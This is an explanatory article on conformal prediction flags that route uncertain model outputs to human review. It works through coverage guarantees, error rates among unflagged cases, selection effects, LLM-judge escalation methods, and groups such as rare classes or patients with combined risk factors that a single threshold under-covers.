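# Which cases slip past conformal uncertainty flags used to trigger human review

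## How does a conformal flag decide which cases a person sees?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that measures the uncertainty of a model's predictions. An ordinary classifier gives one answer per case, while a conformal method gives a prediction set, the list of answers that remain plausible for that case. Whoever runs the system chooses the target miss rate, usually written alpha, which limits how often the right answer is missing from the set. With alpha at 0.1, the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed the method from the late 1990s on. It works with any model, accurate or not, and needs only one fairly mild assumption about the data.

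Many schemes for human oversight use the prediction set as a flag that sends a case to a person. If the set holds exactly one answer, software acts on that answer. Otherwise, a person reviews the case. This saves staff time for the harder cases. The sorting rests on a mathematical guarantee, but that guarantee is an average over all cases. Some kinds of cases can go wrong far more often than alpha suggests and still raise no flag. Which kinds these are depends on how the method decides which answers to include in the set.

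### From a model's scores to a prediction set

Most applications use a version called split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps for a classifier:

1. Fit a model on one part of the data.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate answer fits a case according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
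3. Take a calibration set of n further cases with known answers. Compute the score of the right answer in each, sort the n scores from smallest to largest, and use the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−alpha)⌉ as the threshold. The half-brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and keep the answers whose score is at or below the threshold.

The calibration cases must not be used to fit the model. Models usually fit their training cases better than new ones, so scores from the training data would be too low, which would make the threshold too low as well.

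A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into moles, keratoses (harmless growths) and melanomas (a cancer). Alpha is 0.1 and there are 19 calibration cases, whose right answers have these scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.65, 0.91

The position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is 0.65. An answer stays in the prediction set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.35. Two new photographs come in, with the scores in brackets behind the model's probabilities:

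| | Mole | Keratosis | Melanoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.90 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.93) | 0.03 (0.97) | mole |
| Photograph B | 0.48 (0.52) | 0.12 (0.88) | 0.40 (0.60) | mole, melanoma |

The software files A as a mole without human review and sends B to a dermatologist. Nothing in the procedure checks whether A really is a mole, and it might not be. In the last calibration case, which scored 0.91, the model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.09. If a new case had the same probability on the right answer, with 0.85 on one wrong answer and 0.06 on the other, its prediction set would contain only the wrong answer with 0.85, and the software wouldn't flag it. A missed case is one that the model gets wrong and the software doesn't flag.

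A stricter alpha raises the threshold. At 0.05, the position is 19 and the threshold is 0.91, so B's set grows to all three answers while A's still has one. At 0.01, the position is 20, but the list has only 19 scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so every answer stays in every set and every case goes to a person. An alpha of 0.01 can exclude answers only if there are at least 99 calibration cases.

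### Why the right answer usually makes it into the set

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the new case and the calibration cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, as do random draws without replacement from a single set of files. A clinic that calibrates on last year's patients and then buys a different scanner probably violates it.

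The score of the new case's right answer is still unknown, but together with the 19 calibration scores it makes a group of twenty. Given exchangeability, and leaving ties aside, it is equally likely to hold any rank in that group. The prediction set includes the right answer exactly when its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. That is the same as being among the 18 smallest of all twenty, which has a chance of 18 in 20, or 90%. For any number n of calibration scores, the chance is ⌈(n+1)(1−alpha)⌉ divided by n+1, which is never below 1−alpha. Ties can only raise it. The formula uses n+1 because the new case counts as one of the group.

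This argument does not depend on the quality of the model, so the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data very badly, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. Such a model produces large prediction sets, which lead to more flags in an oversight scheme.

The 90% is a probability over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case. In practice, someone calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, and that threshold's coverage (the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer) may be above or below 90%. With only 19 calibration cases, the threshold has an 8.3% chance of a true coverage below 80%, assuming the cases are independent and the scores have no ties. This is the binomial probability that at least 18 of the 19 scores fall in the lowest 80% of the score distribution. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation of the coverage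 around 90% is just under one percentage point.

### One answer, several answers, none

The standard flag rule depends on how many answers are in the prediction set. If there is one, the case is handled automatically. If there are several, the case is treated as ambiguous, and if there are none, as unusual; both kinds go to a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule for two-answer problems, using "ambiguity rejection" when both labels remain in the set and "novelty rejection" when neither does. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to groups of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) that debate multiple-choice questions. The reviewer gets the shortened list of candidates when there are several, and does a full manual review when there are none.

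An empty set may be a sign of extreme ambiguity rather than of an unusual case. In the lesion example, a set is empty only if no answer reaches 0.35, which with three answers means that the model's probabilities are almost equal. A photograph that is actually unusual, perhaps of a tattoo, could get 0.9 for "mole" and pass as a one-answer case. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) point out in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that the meaning of an empty set also depends on the score. It typically marks a highly ambiguous case when the score is the plain probability. "Adaptive" scores add up the probabilities from the top answer down to the candidate, and an empty set then usually indicates extreme confidence, so their system accepts the model's answer without human review.

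Other designers replace empty sets with labels, and which labels they choose affects whether a person sees the case. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung-cancer study, fills an empty set with both possible labels, so the patient counts as ambiguous. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which sorts cases into violations and non-violations, adds only the model's top label. Its rule is to proceed when the set holds one label, so a case in which neither label passed the test goes through without review.

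When the model predicts a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure, the prediction set is an interval, and the usual flag is a wide interval. Which cases get flagged depends on the score. The simplest score, the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the true value, gives every case an interval of the same width, so a flag based on width would catch every case or none. Dividing that difference by an estimate of the local noise gives wider intervals where the data are noisier, so the flag can pick out those cases. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses interval width to measure the uncertainty of LLMs that grade other systems' texts. On a five-point grading scale, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) suggests accepting the grade if at most two ratings remain in the set and considering a human annotator if all five do.

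### Where such flags route cases

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) tested a conformal flag on digitised prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial. With alpha at 0.1%, the system flagged 175 of 794 biopsies (22%) for human review. Of the 619 it did not flag, it got one wrong, calling a cancer benign. Without the conformal step, the same classifier made 14 errors on the 794 biopsies. This comparison slightly overstates the flag's benefit, since someone still has to read the 175 flagged biopsies and may get some of them wrong.

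Robots use the rule to decide when to ask for help. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 planner that scores candidate actions and builds a conformal set from them. The robot carries out the action if only one remains, and asks a person if several do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes that poor scores lead to overly large sets, and the robot then asks for help too often.

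Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published a reference design for banks and insurers in which an LLM classifies items and sends any case without a one-answer set to a human reviewer. Its demonstration uses exam questions in econometrics, marketing, management and sociology, with 306 calibration cases and a target of 90%. The threshold was 0.85, so any answer with a probability of 0.15 or more stayed in the set. Empty sets cannot occur here, because the largest of four probabilities is always at least 0.25. About 40% of the questions in the two ordinary test batches went to human review. When the designers mixed in questions on which the model had low confidence, the share rose to 58.6%. All of these are research tests or worked designs, so they are better evidence of how the rule behaves than of how widely anyone relies on it.

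Many commercial escalation systems skip the conformal step and compare a confidence score with a cut-off. CloudFactory's *The Risk of All-AI*, a vendor's description of its own service, gives the example of a system that inspects excavators for dents and sends a case to a human when glare on the lens lowers the confidence score to 65%. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe a content moderation system, developed largely at the company Zefr, in which a second model estimates the probability that the LLM's verdict is correct. Cases below a cut-off go to a reviewer. They choose the cut-off to minimise the combined cost of errors and reviews on held-out data, but the method has no coverage guarantee.

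With only two possible answers, one threshold for both and the plain probability score, a conformal flag is a confidence cut-off. It sends a case to a person whenever the model's top probability falls below a fixed level that calibration sets. Wang and colleagues compared the approaches on ten-option exam questions. Their debating models had agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases, and the conformal flag, at an alpha of 0.05, caught 81.9% of them. Cut-offs on the top probability, or on how spread out the probabilities were, caught about as many. The conformal version adds the coverage guarantee and a list of candidate answers for the reviewer. Both designs will tend to let through the kinds of case that a model gets confidently wrong.

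### What an average over all cases allows

The guarantee so far is for marginal coverage, which is averaged over all cases. A patient would presumably want the stronger property of conditional coverage, which is coverage of at least 1−alpha among cases with the same features, whatever those features are. If X is the features, Y the right answer and C(X) the prediction set, marginal coverage requires P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−alpha, while conditional coverage requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−alpha for almost every x.

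Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, as a range such as 10 to 15 mmHg. With marginal coverage of 95%, the doctor's ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. For example, if patients under 25 are 4% of those who come to the clinic, 99% coverage among everyone else brings overall coverage to just over 95%, even if every range given to the younger patients is wrong.

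The overall miss rate limits each group's miss rate, because a group's share of all cases multiplied by its miss rate cannot exceed the overall rate. This limit is weaker for smaller groups. With an overall rate of 5%, a group that makes up a fifth of patients can have a miss rate of up to 25%, and a group that makes up a twentieth or less can have a miss rate of 100%. Barber and colleagues think marginal coverage is insufficient for practical purposes because a patient who gets a wrong range is not helped by another patient's very accurate one. Full conditional coverage, however, requires either further assumptions about the data or sets too large to be useful.

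A prediction set that leaves out the right answer can be empty, hold several wrong answers, or hold a single wrong one. Under the standard rule, a person sees the case in the first two situations and has a chance to correct it, but a single wrong answer goes through without review. Because coverage counts all three alike, it does not by itself determine how often a system hands cases over or how often it errs when it acts alone, as *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) argues.

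## What does the guarantee say about the cases nobody reviews?

With alpha at 0.1, at most 10% of all prediction sets omit the right answer, on average. But someone who relies on the flag needs to know the unflagged error rate, which is the share of unflagged cases that are wrong. This rate can be far above alpha because many, and in some settings all, of the sets that omit the right answer go unflagged.

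### From coverage to the unflagged error rate

The arithmetic is simplest for a classifier with two possible answers and no empty sets. Each set then holds either one answer or both. A set with both always includes the right one, so every miss is a set whose single answer is wrong, and the software acts on it without review. As a share of all cases, the misses are one minus the coverage. As a share of the unflagged cases, they are:

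unflagged error rate = (1 − coverage) / (1 − flag rate)

At exactly 90% coverage, 1,000 cases include 100 misses. If 60% of the cases are flagged for human review, all the misses are among the other 400, so 25% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If only 10% are flagged, the 100 misses are among 900 cases, and 11% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

| Flag rate | Unflagged cases out of 1,000 | Unflagged error rate at 90% coverage | Unflagged error rate at 95% coverage |
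|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 11% | 6% |
| 30% | 700 | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 400 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 200 | 50% | 25% |

At a fixed coverage, a higher flag rate raises the error rate among the unflagged cases, even though it looks more cautious. The number of misses stays at 100 whatever the flag rate, and none of them can be in a two-answer set. Extra flags therefore only move correct answers from the software to the reviewers. A higher flag rate at the same coverage usually comes from a weaker model, which more often leaves both answers plausible.

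A stricter alpha reduces misses but raises the flag rate, so the error rate among unflagged cases falls only if misses shrink by a larger proportion than the number of unflagged cases. Going from 90% coverage with 60% flagged to 95% coverage with 80% flagged halves both the misses and the unflagged cases, so the error rate stays at 25% while the reviewers' workload grows by a third.

A good model with a very strict alpha can still leave very few errors among unflagged cases. For the Stockholm biopsy study, the formula gives an unflagged error rate of 0.13%, or 0.8 expected errors, and the system made one.

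### Empty sets and small calibration sets

An empty set is always a miss, but under the standard rule it goes to a person. It therefore uses up some of the allowed misses without causing a missed case. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the corrected formula for two answers:

unflagged error rate = (alpha − share of empty sets) / share of one-answer sets

The proof is for an online version of conformal prediction, which learns the right answer after each case and breaks ties at random, so that its miss rate is exactly alpha. In practice, counts can replace the shares. Suppose a system with alpha at 0.1 processes 1,000 cases and produces 30 empty sets, 570 one-answer sets and 400 two-answer sets. The estimated error rate among the one-answer sets is (100 − 30) / 570, or 12.3%. A hospital could calculate this from its logs on the first day, without knowing the right answers for the new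 cases, as long as the new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The estimate gets noisy when alpha is large, because there are then many empty sets and few one-answer sets. It also works within a group defined by known features, such as patients over 70, if that group has its own threshold.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers on one-answer sets ignored the risk of calibrating a threshold whose true miss rate is above its target. Their remedy is to calibrate at a stricter level, alpha − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h), where h is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance of ending up with a bad threshold. With 500 calibration cases and δ at 0.1, one has to calibrate at 5.2% to be 90% sure that the true miss rate is at most 10%. The unflagged error rate is then at most 0.10 minus the share of empty sets, divided by the share of one-answer sets.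 (The paper's own formula has the stricter level in place of the 0.10. That appears to be a slip, since it would make the bound too low.)

Not every combination of flag rate and error rate is possible. In one example, with a simple nearest-neighbour model on the qsar-biodeg dataset, no alpha gave more than about 40% of cases a one-answer set, so the flag rate could not go below about 60%. Some flag rates occurred at two alphas, because raising alpha turned some two-answer sets into one-answer sets and about as many one-answer sets into empty ones. The lower alpha is then the better choice, because it gives a lower error rate for the same amount of review.

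### More than two possible answers

With three or more possible answers, a set can hold several wrong ones. Such a miss raises a flag, so the formula turns into an upper bound:

unflagged error rate ≤ alpha / (1 − flag rate)

The true rate may be well below this bound, depending on how many of the misses are in one-answer sets. That number depends on the nonconformity score. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed scores that produce as many one-answer sets as possible. In the most extreme version, each set holds either the model's top answer or every possible answer. All misses are then in one-answer sets and go unflagged, as in the two-answer case, so the bound is exact.

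They tested it on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, with a small language model (Llama-3.1-8B) and 95% coverage. The extreme version flagged 54% of the questions, so 11% of its unflagged answers were wrong. The plain probability score flagged 68% at the same coverage, so up to 15% of its unflagged answers could be wrong. The actual share was lower, because some of its misses were in sets with two or three answers, which go to a reviewer who might notice the error. Coverage and flag rate alone don't show which version's unflagged answers were safer.

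Flagging fewer cases also gives the reviewer less help with each one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the extreme version cut one model's flag rate from 47% to 25%, but it listed all 1,000 categories for each flagged photograph, which doesn't help the person who has to label it. A compromise score flagged 37% of photographs, with an average of 2.5 categories per set.

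### Why selection breaks the guarantee, and how to restore it

The coverage guarantee depends on the right answer's score being equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration scores. This stops being true once someone selects cases by looking at their prediction sets.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the threshold is 0.65, so an answer stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.35. A set has only one answer when the model gives its top answer a probability above 0.65. In those cases, the right answer's score (one minus its probability) is below 0.35 if the model is right and above 0.65 if it is wrong. Cases with scores in between have two-answer sets and go to a person. Those sets always contain the right answer, so every miss is among the one-answer sets that nobody reviews.

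Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an earlier drug discovery analysis by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès. Among compounds whose prediction set contained only "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong, although alpha was 1%. Jin and Ren have the same concern about the biopsy design, where a small set amounts to approval of the model's answer.

A proposed alternative is selection-conditional coverage, which means coverage of at least 1 − alpha among the selected cases. The method first applies a selection rule, such as selecting cases whose ordinary prediction set holds one answer. For each selected case, it then substitutes each calibration case in turn and checks whether the rule would have selected that calibration case too. The calibration cases that pass form a reference set, and only their scores determine the threshold for the selected case.

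Conditional on the rule selecting it, the new case is exchangeable with the reference set, so the argument about ranks still applies. The rule may use all of the data, but its choices must not depend on the order of the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a closely related procedure as a generalisation of calibrating each group separately, with the selected cases as the group.

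If the repaired sets are used as a flag, the guarantee doesn't cover the cases that remain unflagged. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 calibration cases have one-answer sets and that 100 of these are wrong. Coverage of 90% among such cases allows only about 40 misses, so the threshold has to rise, and many of the sets gain a second answer and now need human review. If 200 of 400 new cases with one-answer sets keep a single answer, all 40 misses are among them, and 20% of the unflagged cases are wrong. The guarantee holds for the 400 cases selected in the first round, but picking out the one-answer sets again is a new selection that it doesn't cover.

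Other methods aim for a low false coverage rate, which is the expected share of misses among the selected cases, counted as zero when no cases are selected. Jin and Ren note that, for a single new case, ordinary conformal sets already keep this rate at or below alpha. With only one case, the rate is the chance that the case is both selected and a miss, so it can be low even when a selected case is likely to be a miss.

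### Controlling the unflagged error rate directly

A designer who only needs a flag can drop the prediction sets and put the limit on the unflagged error rate itself. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for LLMs that judge which of two texts is better. A verdict counts as an error if it differs from the human choice, or from the majority when there are several annotators. The software accepts verdicts whose confidence reaches a cut-off and abstains on the rest. The cut-off comes from a calibration set with human verdicts:

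1. Give each verdict a confidence score. Theirs comes from prompting the model several times, typically with examples of a different annotator's choices each time, and averaging the resulting probabilities.
2. For a candidate cut-off, count the calibration cases that reach it and the errors among them.
3. Compute an exact binomial upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ.
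4. Start with the strictest cut-off and lower it step by step for as long as the bound is at or below alpha. Use the last cut-off that passed.

For example, let alpha and δ both be 0.1, and suppose that 200 calibration cases reach the cut-off. With 12 errors, the observed rate is 6% and the bound is 8.8%, so the cut-off passes. With 15 errors, the observed rate is 7.5%, still below 10%, but the bound is 10.5%, so the search stops. Even with no errors, the bound is above 10% until there are 22 accepted cases, so the sequence has to begin at a cut-off that accepts at least that many.

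The last step, fixed-sequence testing, corrects for trying many cut-offs. Someone who tried a hundred and kept whichever looked best would have a hundred chances of a lucky pass. With a fixed order, the search can end on an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most alpha.

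The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score leaves fewer verdicts to accept. When GPT-4 compared summaries of forum posts, its own probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 20 percentage points on average. Simulating annotators reduced the gap to about 4 points.

The main experiment used these summaries, with 500 calibration cases, a target of 90% agreement, δ at 0.1 and 1,000 random splits of the data. Three models worked in sequence. Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5 took the cases on which Mistral was not confident enough, and GPT-4 took what was left. Each had its own cut-off and a third of δ. Jung and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of using GPT-4 alone:

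| Method | Share of cases judged | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepted if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, loosest cut-off with an observed error rate below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, cut-offs from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The success rate of 90.8% is almost exactly the 90% guaranteed with a δ of 0.1. The last two methods judged similar shares of the cases, but the one without the upper bound met the target in fewer than half of its runs. An observed error rate just under the limit is about as likely to understate the true rate as to overstate it. The two methods also used different models, which may account for some of the difference.

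In a separate test on chatbot answers, several people annotated each case. On average, 90% of a case's annotators chose the majority verdict on cases the system accepted, compared with 82% on the cases it left for people. Those cases were thus somewhat more contestable, so a reviewer's verdict on them is a less certain standard.

### Later tests

These 2024 results come from models that are now much weaker than the best current ones, and they concern a choice between two texts. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to a choice among ten texts, using newer judges with up to 120 billion parameters. They aimed for 81% agreement in at least 90% of random splits. The one-step procedure reached 81% agreement in only about 48% to 79% of splits, depending on the judge, the dataset and the confidence score. A two-step version first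 makes a conformal shortlist, then accepts a winner only if it is clearly ahead of the rest. This version reached 81% agreement in more than 90% of splits.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that stop tracking agreement when a model has to divide its probability among ten texts. This is at best part of the explanation. If the cut-offs and their order are set beforehand, an erratic score should make the search stop early, but it should not raise the probability of a false pass above δ. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For one judge, agreement averaged 74% across splits with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet 48% of the splits reportedly reached 81%. With that average and spread, no more than about 11% could have. The experiment is a reason to test the procedure on one's own task, but the size of the shortfall is doubtful.

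The two-step version also has the selection problem. Its shortlist contains the text people prefer in 90% of all cases, but not necessarily in 90% of the accepted ones. The combined guarantee therefore also assumes that the shortlist does not get less reliable as the judge's confidence rises. Li and colleagues found that this roughly held on their data.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the same kind of binomial bound for judges that check factual answers. If a judge's uncertainty is too high, it searches the web and tries again, and if its uncertainty is still too high, the system marks the case for human review. With a 20% limit on errors, the system accepted 7% of one judge's verdicts on a set of search-engine questions without web access and 82% with it, so far fewer cases needed review. Across 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset,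 the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below every limit tested.

With a strict limit of 5%, however, no judge had more than 21% of its verdicts accepted on any dataset, and outside the easiest dataset most had almost none accepted. The judges had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones would presumably have more accepted. The proof also doesn't quite match the main procedure, because it assumes a pair of cut-offs chosen in advance, while the procedure searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most cases. Badshah and colleagues also report a more conservative version that corrects for the search.

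Even when the bound holds, it limits only the average error rate over the accepted cases. As with marginal coverage, the judge could still be wrong about every case in a small enough group.

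## Which cases does a single threshold under-cover, and why?

A conformal flag applies the same threshold to every case, although a model does much better on some kinds of cases than on others. On the kinds it does badly on, the right answers have higher nonconformity scores, so more of them exceed the threshold.

### Groups with more large errors

Suppose software forecasts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. For 90% of patients, its errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. The other 10% have kidney disease, which makes their response harder to predict, and their errors have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The nonconformity score is the size of the error, and alpha is 0.1. With a large calibration set, the threshold is about 9.7 mmHg, so every patient's range extends 9.7 mmHg either side of the forecast. This range contains the true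 value for 94.7% of the larger group but only 48% of the kidney patients. Coverage across all patients is 90%, which meets the target.

The kidney patients would need a threshold of 24.7 mmHg to reach 90% coverage. Calibrating on ten times as many patients wouldn't achieve that, because it would only make the estimate of the single 9.7 mmHg threshold more precise.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, state the general rule. Let q be the shared threshold, and let F_a(t) be the share of cases in group a whose right answer has a score of at most t. The coverage of group a is then F_a(q). Let q_a be the lowest threshold that would give the group coverage of 1 − alpha. The group is under-covered exactly when q_a is greater than q, and the shortfall is the share of its scores that lie between the two. In the example, 42% of the kidney patients' errors are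 between 9.7 and 24.7 mmHg. The size of the calibration set appears nowhere in the rule. (Too few calibration cases are a separate problem, which arises once a group gets its own threshold.)

Whether a group is under-covered depends only on the upper end of its score distribution. A group can have smaller errors than everyone else on average and still be under-covered if enough of its errors are very large.

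Zhong and colleagues checked the rule on forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers. In 90 comparisons involving larger groups, coverage fell as the ratio of q_a to q rose (correlation −0.83). Some such relationship follows from the definition of coverage, but it is more useful to know that it appeared in groups large enough to make a shortage of data an unlikely cause.

A stricter alpha helps these groups less than it helps others. At an alpha of 0.05, the threshold in the blood pressure example rises to 12.7 mmHg, and coverage rises to 98.9% for the larger group and 60% for the kidney patients. Total misses fall by half, but the kidney patients' share of them rises from 52% to about 80%.

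### How badly one group can fare

For a group with a share p of all cases and a miss rate of m, p × m cannot exceed alpha. The bound on the group's miss rate is therefore:

m ≤ min(1, alpha / p)

Barber and colleagues use the same step in one of their proofs. If a group's share of cases, p, is at least alpha, the group reaches the bound only when it accounts for every miss, so all other cases have 100% coverage. A group whose share is below alpha can be missed every time while some other cases are missed too.

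Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, describe the trade between two groups as a kind of conservation. If overall coverage is exactly on target, then

smaller group's shortfall = (larger group's share / smaller group's share) × larger group's surplus

With a split of 90% to 10%, every percentage point by which the larger group exceeds the target costs the smaller group nine.

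An example with two possible answers and no empty sets shows what this does to a flag. There are 900 easy cases, which have coverage of 95%, five points above a 90% target. The 100 hard cases must then be 45 points below it, at 45%. Suppose the software flags 10% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
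| Coverage | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Misses | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Flag rate | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Unflagged cases | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| Unflagged error rate | 5.6% | 79% | 11.4% |

All 100 misses are in one-answer sets, so nobody reviews them. The hard group makes up only a tenth of all cases but contains most of the misses, even though its flag rate is three times that of the easy group. Flag rates alone might therefore give the false impression that hard cases are especially well protected.

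An unflagged error rate of 79% is worse than tossing a coin. If staff could recognise the hard cases in advance, they could reverse the model's answers and be right 79% of the time. Rates this high are therefore most likely in groups defined by their correct answer, which nobody knows beforehand.

### Rare right answers

A single threshold can under-cover rare diseases and rare kinds of harm. A classifier that has seen few examples of an answer tends to give it a low probability even when that answer is correct. Most calibration cases also have the common answer, with scores near zero, so the threshold can be low enough to exclude much of the rare answer's score range and still meet the overall coverage target.

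Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov measured the effect on four public datasets of molecules, using a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), a 90% target and ten random splits of the data. The table compares their results with the lowest coverage that the alpha/p bound permits at exactly 90% overall:

| Question about the molecule | Share with the rarer answer | Lowest coverage the bound permits | Measured coverage of the rarer answer |
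|---|---|---|---|
| Does it block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's? | 46% | 78% | 89.4% |
| Does it cross the blood–brain barrier? | 23% | 57% | 64.8% |
| Does it trigger a cellular stress response? | 16% | 38% | 38.9% |
| Did it fail clinical trials for toxicity? | 8% | 0% | 4.2% |

In the third dataset, nearly all the misses were molecules with the rarer answer, which is close to the worst possible result. The last figure is rough because each split had only about 28 toxic molecules for testing. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov say that their conservation formula predicts the size of the gap. For the blood–brain barrier it gives 63.6%, close to the measured 64.8%. But the calculation uses the measured coverage of the common answer, so it is not an independent prediction.

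Cases with a rare answer can still be flagged when coverage of that answer is low. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested 15 imbalanced datasets with a 90% coverage target and found average coverage of 30.5% for the rarer answer. The most extreme case was component failure in heavy trucks, which made up 1.7% of records. Gradient-boosted models (another kind of decision-tree ensemble) covered 0.8% of those failures.

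The coverage figure doesn't separate failing trucks that the software passed as healthy from those with empty sets, which count as misses but go to a technician. Fewer than 99% of the failing trucks may therefore have slipped past the flag. A model that always answers "no failure" is right 98.3% of the time on these data. When a two-answer model is right much more often than the target requires, the threshold falls below 0.5. No set can then hold both answers, and a case gets an empty set unless the model is very sure of one of them. Even a truck with a 90% predicted chance of failure may well have an empty set.

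When there are many possible answers, the same imbalance can affect hundreds of them. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, used photographs of 1,081 plant species, a few very common and most rare. At 90% coverage overall, 421 species had coverage of 50% or less. Ding et al. suggest that the classifier consistently gives rare species probabilities near zero. Chance inflates the count somewhat, because many species have only a few test photographs. A species with two test photographs would show coverage of 50% or less about one time in five even if its true coverage were 90%. That rate is lower for any other number of photographs, so chance is unlikely to explain all 421 species, which are 39% of the total.

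An answer can also be under-covered because it is hard to tell from others, even if it isn't rare. ImageNet's test photographs are spread evenly over its 1,000 categories, but *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports coverage of only 65.8% at a 90% target for a category of audio equipment, the lowest of 300 categories examined. The categories closest to it in the classifier were other audio equipment. In medical images, rarity and difficulty may well coincide. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that on a set of skin photographs, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma.

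### Confident errors

A miss becomes a missed case when the model gives one wrong answer a good score and the right answer a bad one. In the blood–brain barrier data, the software left 95% of the molecules unflagged, and 89.7% of those answers were right. Among molecules with the rarer answer, it left 84% unflagged, and only 58.4% of those answers were right. These figures imply that molecules with the rarer answer made up 23% of the total but more than 80% of the missed cases. As in the two-group example, the software also flagged them much more often, at 16% compared with about 2% for molecules with the common answer.

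Some confident errors come from an overconfident model, which has perhaps learned to rely on a misleading cue, but even a perfect model would make some. Suppose 1,000 photographs of skin lesions look alike in every respect the model can detect, but 950 show moles and 50 show melanomas. The best possible prediction for each photograph is 95% mole and 5% melanoma. With the threshold of 0.65 from the first lesion example, every set contains only "mole", and all 50 melanomas pass without review. Coverage among photographs with these features is still 95%, so the system could satisfy even the stronger guarantee of conditional coverage while missing every melanoma in this batch.

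The molecules seem to fit this second explanation at least in part. The random forest wasn't wildly overconfident, since its probabilities were off by only about 4 percentage points on average. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov then looked at the molecules that were given a single, wrong answer. In one test split, 13 molecules with the rarer answer had a plain benzene ring as their core, and the software was wrong and raised no flag on 9 of them. The same happened with all three molecules built on pyridine, another very common ring. Complex, distinctive cores produced no such errors. These are small numbers from a single split, and the worst cores might differ in another. Still, a search for strange-looking cases would probably have missed these errors, because the molecules were of ordinary types that occur with both answers, and the model gave them the more common one.

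A better model can separate some cases that a weaker one cannot. On the same data, coverage of the rarer answer was 72.4% with a language model pretrained on millions of chemical formulas, 64.8% with the random forest, and 63.3% with a neural network that represents the molecule as a graph. The language model's coverage was still almost 18 points below the target.

### Several risk factors at once

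A single threshold often under-covers patients with two risk factors more than patients with either one. Each factor may add to the model's errors, which makes very large errors more likely. The group with both factors is also smaller than either of the groups it comes from, so the alpha/p bound allows a higher miss rate.

In the Alzheimer's forecasts, coverage meant that the true values of all the biomarkers fell within their predicted ranges. The target was 90%, but coverage was 86% for carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. It was 75% for patients with a high score on a dementia rating scale and 64% for patients with both. Among carriers, coverage was 71% for those with poor results on a memory and thinking test and 78% for those already diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

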